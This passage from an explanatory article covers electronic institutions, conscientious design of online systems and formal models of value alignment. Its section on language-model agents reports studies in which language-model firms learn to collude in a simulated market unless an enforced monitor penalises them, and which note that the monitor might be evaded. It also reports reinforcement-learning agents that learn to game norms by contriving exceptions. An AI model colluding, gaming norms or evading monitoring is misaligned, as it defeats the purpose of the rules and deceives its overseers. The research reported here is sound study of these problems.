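D'Inverno and colleagues say that the general model neither requires nor rules out any particular form of enforcement, so an engineer could add inspectors, fines or appeals. They exclude only systems whose participants are unable or unwilling to comply with any regulation. The objection is therefore stronger against ISLANDER and AMELI as the group first built them than against the idea of an electronic institution.

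### Later use, and language-model agents

Another drawback of the tools was that one designer had to fix the rules in advance, and AMELI could not change them while an institution was running. Critics also complained that treating every part of a system as a communicating agent took a lot of computation. IIIA responded with later versions that let agents start an institution while the wider system was running, and then with a web-based editor that was less expressive than ISLANDER but much easier to use.

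Other researchers extended the idea. Lopes Cardoso (2010), who thanked Noriega for his encouragement, worked on contracts between firms, where the parties create new norms as they reach agreements. Tomic and colleagues applied institutions to robots by separating the abstract rules from the things they apply to. The rules of football, for example, can govern children using two trees as goalposts or a team of robots on a marked pitch.

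Interest has grown again with agents built on large language models, which can take instructions in ordinary language. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts the explicit, machine-readable norms of older multi-agent systems with the looser verbal norms of these new agents. Designers could sometimes prove that agents following the explicit norms would never reach a bad state, but they have no such proof for a language model, which may not follow its written instructions.

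Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested the difference in a simulated market where two language-model firms repeatedly choose how much of several products to make. The firms can raise prices by dividing the products between them, and earlier research found that they learn to do this without being told to. One version of the market had no rules against collusion, and another prohibited it in the firms' prompts. The third had a public "governance graph" that listed the standings a firm could have, the penalties for evidence of collusion and the way back to good standing. Software monitored the market and applied only the listed penalties.

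With 90 runs of each version, severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules and 5.6% of those with the governance graph. The written prohibition brought no reliable improvement. This is fairly strong evidence that, in a simple market, an enforced rule can work where a merely written one fails. However, the signs of collusion that could bring a penalty came from the same market outcomes that the experimenters used to measure success, so firms with other ways to collude might get around the governance graph more easily.

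The experiment is also relevant to collusion between buyers, which the Fishmarket's governors could not block. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues let the firms decide freely and penalised suspicious patterns afterwards, which is enforcement without regimentation. They cite *Communicating Open Systems* and place their governance graph in the tradition of electronic institutions, although they built their own software to run it. In a companion paper on the wider framework, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) name ISLANDER, AMELI and EIDE among its foundations.

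Other papers of 2026 cite electronic institutions mainly as a precursor. *Governance-Aware Vector Subscriptions for Multi-Agent Knowledge Ecosystems* (2026) uses them as theoretical background for rules about which agents may receive which pieces of shared knowledge. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) treats AMELI as a forerunner in a "modern revival" of institutional control. It also discusses GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a common resource. GovSim scores the models on results that its environment does not enforce, and weaker models do much worse. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) examines whether better rules can make up for weaker models, comparing the gains from changing a group's structure with the gains from using more capable agents.

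Better rules can still fail if an agent follows them as written but defeats their purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, studied agents that learn from rewards and penalties under the supervision of a program that reasons about norms. He identified a problem he calls norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game the norms, for instance by creating a situation where an exception applies.

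## Designing online systems around values

A designer can tell that an agent is gaming a norm only if somebody has stated the norm's purpose separately from the rule. Noriega took the Fishmarket's rules from the auction at Blanes, along with its aims of fair bidding and accountable trade, but did not state those aims separately. From 2016 onwards, he, Verhagen, d'Inverno and Padget argued that designers should first state which values an online system is to serve, then turn those values into rules, and finally check whether the running system serves them.

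### The 2016 manifesto

Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, in *A manifesto for conscientious design of hybrid online social systems*, called on the agent researchers of the COIN workshops to apply their methods to social media, online shops, games and other places where people deal with software as well as with one another. They worried most about hidden agency, meaning anything a system does, or lets others do, without its users being fully aware of it. In one of their examples, researchers collected data on 70,000 users of the dating site OKCupid and made it public online, without real names but with details intimate enough to identify people. OKCupid forced the removal of the data on copyright grounds, and it is unclear whether the users had any say.

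The group's response is conscientious design. A system should be thorough, meaning that it correctly does what its designers intended. It should be mindful of its users, who need to be able to understand it and adapt it to their needs. It should also be responsible to them and to society in matters such as privacy, accountability and who bears the risk when something goes wrong. Much of this comes from value-sensitive design, an older approach in which designers work out whom a technology will affect and what those people value. Noriega and colleagues narrowed it to systems with enforceable rules, where designers can turn values into norms.

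The manifesto's example is uHelp, an IIIA app for single-parent families who help each other with baby-sitting, shopping and school runs. Solidarity means that help is free, reciprocity rules out free riders, and safety means that nobody without proper credentials can collect a child. The families can change the rules. A prototype had already gone through field tests with real users, though the manifesto gives no results.

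The group proposed to build new systems, test existing ones for problems such as hidden agency, and write add-ons that would warn users when a service conflicted with their values. They did not want to challenge Facebook directly. This approach was realistic, but the companies with the most hidden agency probably have the least reason to cooperate.

### From a value to a working norm

In *Ethical Online AI Systems through Conscientious Design* (2021), Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues turned the manifesto into a method for practitioners. By then they called their systems online institutions, which are much like electronic institutions except that the designer also has to consider their surroundings. The designer looks at an online institution from three sides: the part of the world where people use it, the rules, and the technology that carries out the rules. In Uber, for example, the ride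 happens in the world, the policy on ratings is one of the rules, and the app is part of the technology. The policy has no consequence in the world unless a passenger's rating affects which drivers the app selects later.

The method has three stages. The designer first interprets a value by naming behaviour, or measurable signs, that would count as serving it. The designer then implements the value as a fixed feature of the software, an explicit norm, or information that may change people's decisions. Finally, the designer assesses how well the system serves the value.

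The online game League of Legends shows how hard implementation can be. To curb abuse between team-mates, the company first let a jury of selected players judge complaints. It then switched to automatic penalties, which critics found opaque, and later let players reward each other for good conduct. Noriega and colleagues point out that the company still decides what breaks the rules of honour.

*Design heuristics for ethical online institutions* (2022), by Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues, goes through the stages in more detail using Easyrider, a fictional service for selling train tickets. The railway company owns the service, an engineer builds it, and passengers and travel agencies' software agents use it. All of them take part in choosing and interpreting the values.

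Passengers, for instance, want flexibility. The designers first decide what would achieve it, such as being able to buy a ticket at the last minute, and then look for means, such as later deadlines and ticket machines at the station. The later deadline becomes a norm that lets passengers buy or return a ticket until five minutes before departure. The machines also need norms, and the railway has to decide whether they are worth the cost. To check the result, Easyrider counts the tickets sold close to departure, and the value counts as satisfied if they make up more than 10% of all sales.

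That check is the weakest step. A passenger may value the freedom to buy late but rarely use it. The railway could also game the indicator, much as agents can game norms, by holding back seats until the last hour to pass the 10% mark.

Values also conflict. The railway wants between 60% and 80% of seats occupied, which is enough to pay for the train but leaves passengers some comfort, while passengers also want low fares. When somebody is dissatisfied, the designers go back through the steps and can add another indicator, change the weight of each value or lower a threshold. Easyrider could therefore count as "aligned" because its passengers had agreed to expect less. The owner makes the final decision on whether to release the system.

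Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues set out the assumptions behind this approach in *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions* (2023). The main one, which they call the objective stance, is that designers can measure a system's alignment with a value from observable facts about its current state. They divide each value into goals, score every state for each goal, set a minimum acceptable score and combine the results. They then look for actions that strongly affect the most important goals, check for side effects on the other goals, and regulate those actions first.

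The designers judge a system by its scores, but also by whether other rules would achieve the same at a lower cost and whether each stakeholder, judging by their own values, accepts the rules. The aim is a "provably aligned" system, by which Noriega and colleagues mean one whose alignment can be checked objectively, though not necessarily by mathematical proof. They offer a way to design online institutions and don't claim to have solved value alignment in general.

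### Alignment as a number

Noriega had already helped to write a mathematical version of the idea. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) define how far a norm promotes a value and give a way to calculate it. Sierra and colleagues had presented the paper at a workshop in 2019.

The model describes the world as a set of states and a set of transitions, each leading from one state to another through an action. A norm changes the transitions. For example, receiving a salary leads to a state in which the worker has all of it if there is no income tax, but 80% of it if there is a 20% tax.

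A value appears as a preference between states. Prfᵥ(s, s′) is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how much a particular agent prefers state s′ to state s with respect to value v. A path is a chain of transitions, each starting where the previous one ended. For that agent, the alignment of norm n with value v is

Algn(n, v) = (sum of Prfᵥ(s, s′) over every step s → s′ of every path) ÷ (total number of steps in all the paths),

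where the paths are those possible once the norm is in force. The result is the average improvement per step, by the agent's own standard. A positive number means that the norm promotes the value and a negative one that it works against it. To compare two norms, one subtracts. If there are too many paths to list, a computer can take a random sample of a fixed length.

Sierra and colleagues tried this on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The researchers compared three norms: no tax, a flat tax of a third, and an incremental tax that takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. They sampled 20,000 paths of ten games each. At least one player chose at random, and in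 most comparisons the other always made the same move.

They also gave "equality" four different meanings. In the strictest, the player wants to reduce the gap between the two totals, measured as a share of the larger one. Under this meaning, the incremental tax came out best whenever one of the players always made the same move. Two milder meanings combine equality with the player's own gain. Under these, the norms tied unless the opponent always defected, in which case the incremental tax again came out best. The fourth meaning counts only the player's own gain, which is hardly equality in the ordinary sense, though the formula works equally well with it. In one comparison, it ranked no tax first and the incremental tax last. When both players chose at random, the norms tied under all four meanings.

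The strict result is easy to check by hand. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates in five games out of ten, they finish with 30 and 75 without tax, a gap of 60% of the larger total. The flat tax leaves them with 20 and 50, which is still a gap of 60%. The incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, which narrows the gap to 57%, but together they have less than half the money they would have had without tax.

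The incremental tax also removes the reward for cooperating, because two cooperators now keep 3 each, the same as two defectors. Real players would probably respond by defecting, but the simulated ones could not respond because Sierra and colleagues had deliberately left strategy out. This is a serious gap, because they assume that norms work through incentives. Montes and Sierra (2020) returned to the same game and introduced value-based versions of two game theory ideas: outcomes from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone, and outcomes that can't improve for one player without getting worse for another.

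### A river with three states

A smaller, invented case shows how much depends on the inputs. A river can be full, low or dry. Each season the farmers along it either pump, which lowers it by one level, or rest, which refills it. For the value of conservation, a fall from full to low scores −0.4, a fall from low to dry −0.6, and a recovery from low to full +0.4. For the value of income, a season of pumping scores +0.5 and a season of rest 0. A river that starts full can follow four possible paths over two seasons.

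| Path | Conservation | Income |
|---|---|---|
| full → low → dry | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| full → low → full | 0 | +0.5 |
| full → full → low | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| full → full → full | 0 | 0 |

With no norm, the conservation scores add up to −1.4 over eight steps, an average of −0.175. A norm against pumping from a low river removes the first path. The scores on the remaining three paths add up to −0.4 over six steps, an average of about −0.067. The norm therefore raises the average conservation score by about 0.108, though it is still slightly negative. The average income score falls from 0.25 to about 0.167, a loss of 0.083.

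These results all depend on preferences that somebody has to supply. If a dry river scored −0.9 instead of −0.6, the norm would look much better. Sierra and colleagues say that preferences should depend on relevant properties of each state, such as equal pay if the value is equality between men and women, but they left the exact calculation for later. According to the design papers, stakeholders should choose the indicators and thresholds together. That is reasonable for a ticket service, but it doesn't explain how to convert a value into a number. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, wrote that nobody had yet proposed a foundational computational model of human values, and offered one that draws on social psychology.

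The formula also gives every path the same weight. If the farmers pump whenever they are allowed to, the river runs dry without the norm, with an average of −0.5 per step, and recovers with it, with an average of 0. The norm's advantage is then 0.5, nearly five times the calculated figure. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving less weight to unlikely paths when the probabilities are known. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) adapted the formula to average each path before averaging across paths, so that long paths no longer count for more than short ones. This doesn't change the result for the river, where all paths have the same length, and they too treat all paths as equally likely. They note that their version has not been tested empirically.

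The hardest problem is how to combine values. If conservation and income count equally, the norm comes out ahead by 0.0125, but if income counts double, it falls behind by about 0.019, so whoever sets the weights decides the result. Sierra and colleagues show that with simple averages it doesn't matter whether one combines across values or across people first, but with other methods the order can change the answer. They leave the choice of method open.

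In the 2023 paper, Noriega and colleagues assume that stakeholders can reach consensus on the values, the goals and how to combine them. Each stakeholder makes a separate assessment, so disagreement would at least be visible, but the assumption excludes the most difficult cases. The 2022 heuristics also give a formal say only to owners, engineers and users. A town downstream that depends on the river but never uses the farmers' trading system would be an "indirect" stakeholder, with no guaranteed part in the design.

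Researchers elsewhere have not settled on a definition either. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers and found the definitions diverse and often shallow. A paper by Noriega and colleagues supplied more coded passages than any other for two of the review's six themes, values and the design of systems around them. This measures how much relevant material the paper contained, not whether it was right. Several of the reviewers also work at Padget's university, Bath. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents, which is closer to the repeated revisions of Easyrider than to a single score.

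### Simulating public policy

Simulation can model how people might behave instead of assuming that all paths are equally likely. In *Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, Perello-Moragues and Noriega did this for irrigation, using software agents to represent the people a policy affects. In *On three ethical aspects involved in using agent-based social simulation for policy-making*, Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues (2021) examined urban water management and argued that making values explicit helps to show whether a policy is good as well as effective.

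In *The Use of Agent-based Simulation of Public Policy Design* (2022), Noriega and Plaza proposed using such simulations to study value alignment. Public policy suits this purpose because it has explicit aims and instruments for reaching them, while the people affected act on their own values. A researcher can change a subsidy or a limit on pumping, run the model again and see who ends up better off. The modeller still has to decide what the simulated farmers care about, so the method leaves open where those preferences come from.

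In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, written for a 2023 workshop, Noriega and Plaza treat value alignment as a matter of how autonomy, governance and values affect one another. They argue for a theory of values that would cover societies with artificial members. The 2022 paper on heuristics had already named this project "artificial axiology", after the philosophical study of value, but the project is still more a programme than a theory.

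### Noriega's views on regulating AI

In a Spanish-language magazine essay for general readers, Casanovas and Noriega (2023) discuss how to regulate AI and how to use AI in regulation. They see great opportunities in the technology, but also things that people should not do with it even if they could, and they admit that nobody can yet clearly tell the two apart.

Casanovas and Noriega organise the problem as a series of dilemmas. AI needs human supervision, yet as systems become more autonomous, it starts to seem necessary for them to control themselves or each other. Regulation by software could consist only of rules, but rules have exceptions, so it may also need to allow for contradiction and uncertainty. Programmers usually translate legal texts directly into if–then form, although lawyers can read the same word, such as "contract" or "justice", in opposite ways. Automation can shorten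 waiting times and help people exercise their rights, but it can also increase social control. They think none of these dilemmas has a single solution, and that designers should make their ethical, legal and political assumptions explicit before they build anything.

The third dilemma is relevant to Noriega's own early work, since the Fishmarket's rules were mostly in if–then form. They worked there because nobody disputes what a bid is. The authors warn about extending the method to law in general. They cite Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that automatically and wrongly claimed money back from citizens. They find it disturbing that some promoters of machine-readable legislation want to remove any room for interpreting what lawmakers intended. They accept that governments will probably need AI to handle millions of routine cases, but want staff and time reserved for the difficult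 ones, and a way to correct mistakes.

As part of their answer, Casanovas and Noriega distinguish five levels of governance, according to how far a system makes decisions on its own. The essay doesn't describe each level, but the highest points towards artificial general intelligence, which they said "we know" would arrive slowly, if at all. That forecast has aged badly, and few people could now claim to know that general AI is far off. On November 25, 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of a minimal form of general AI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, as Digg (November 2026) reported in "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". The two forecasts may not refer to the same thing, and Legg's could also be wrong.

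At the end of the essay, its authors say that citizens should be able to take part directly in the spread of these systems, which they regard as irreversible. They say citizens should not blindly delegate their place to companies, governments or a fully autonomous artificial system. uHelp was meant to give its families a similar role, but the authors call for this on a much larger scale and do not offer a design for how to do it.

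Neither the essay nor the conscientious design papers discuss whether AI could cause human extinction or whether its development should pause, and Noriega has made no known statement on either question. The essay's omission of these questions is weak evidence of his opinion. Its web references date from 2022, so he and Casanovas probably wrote it before the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.
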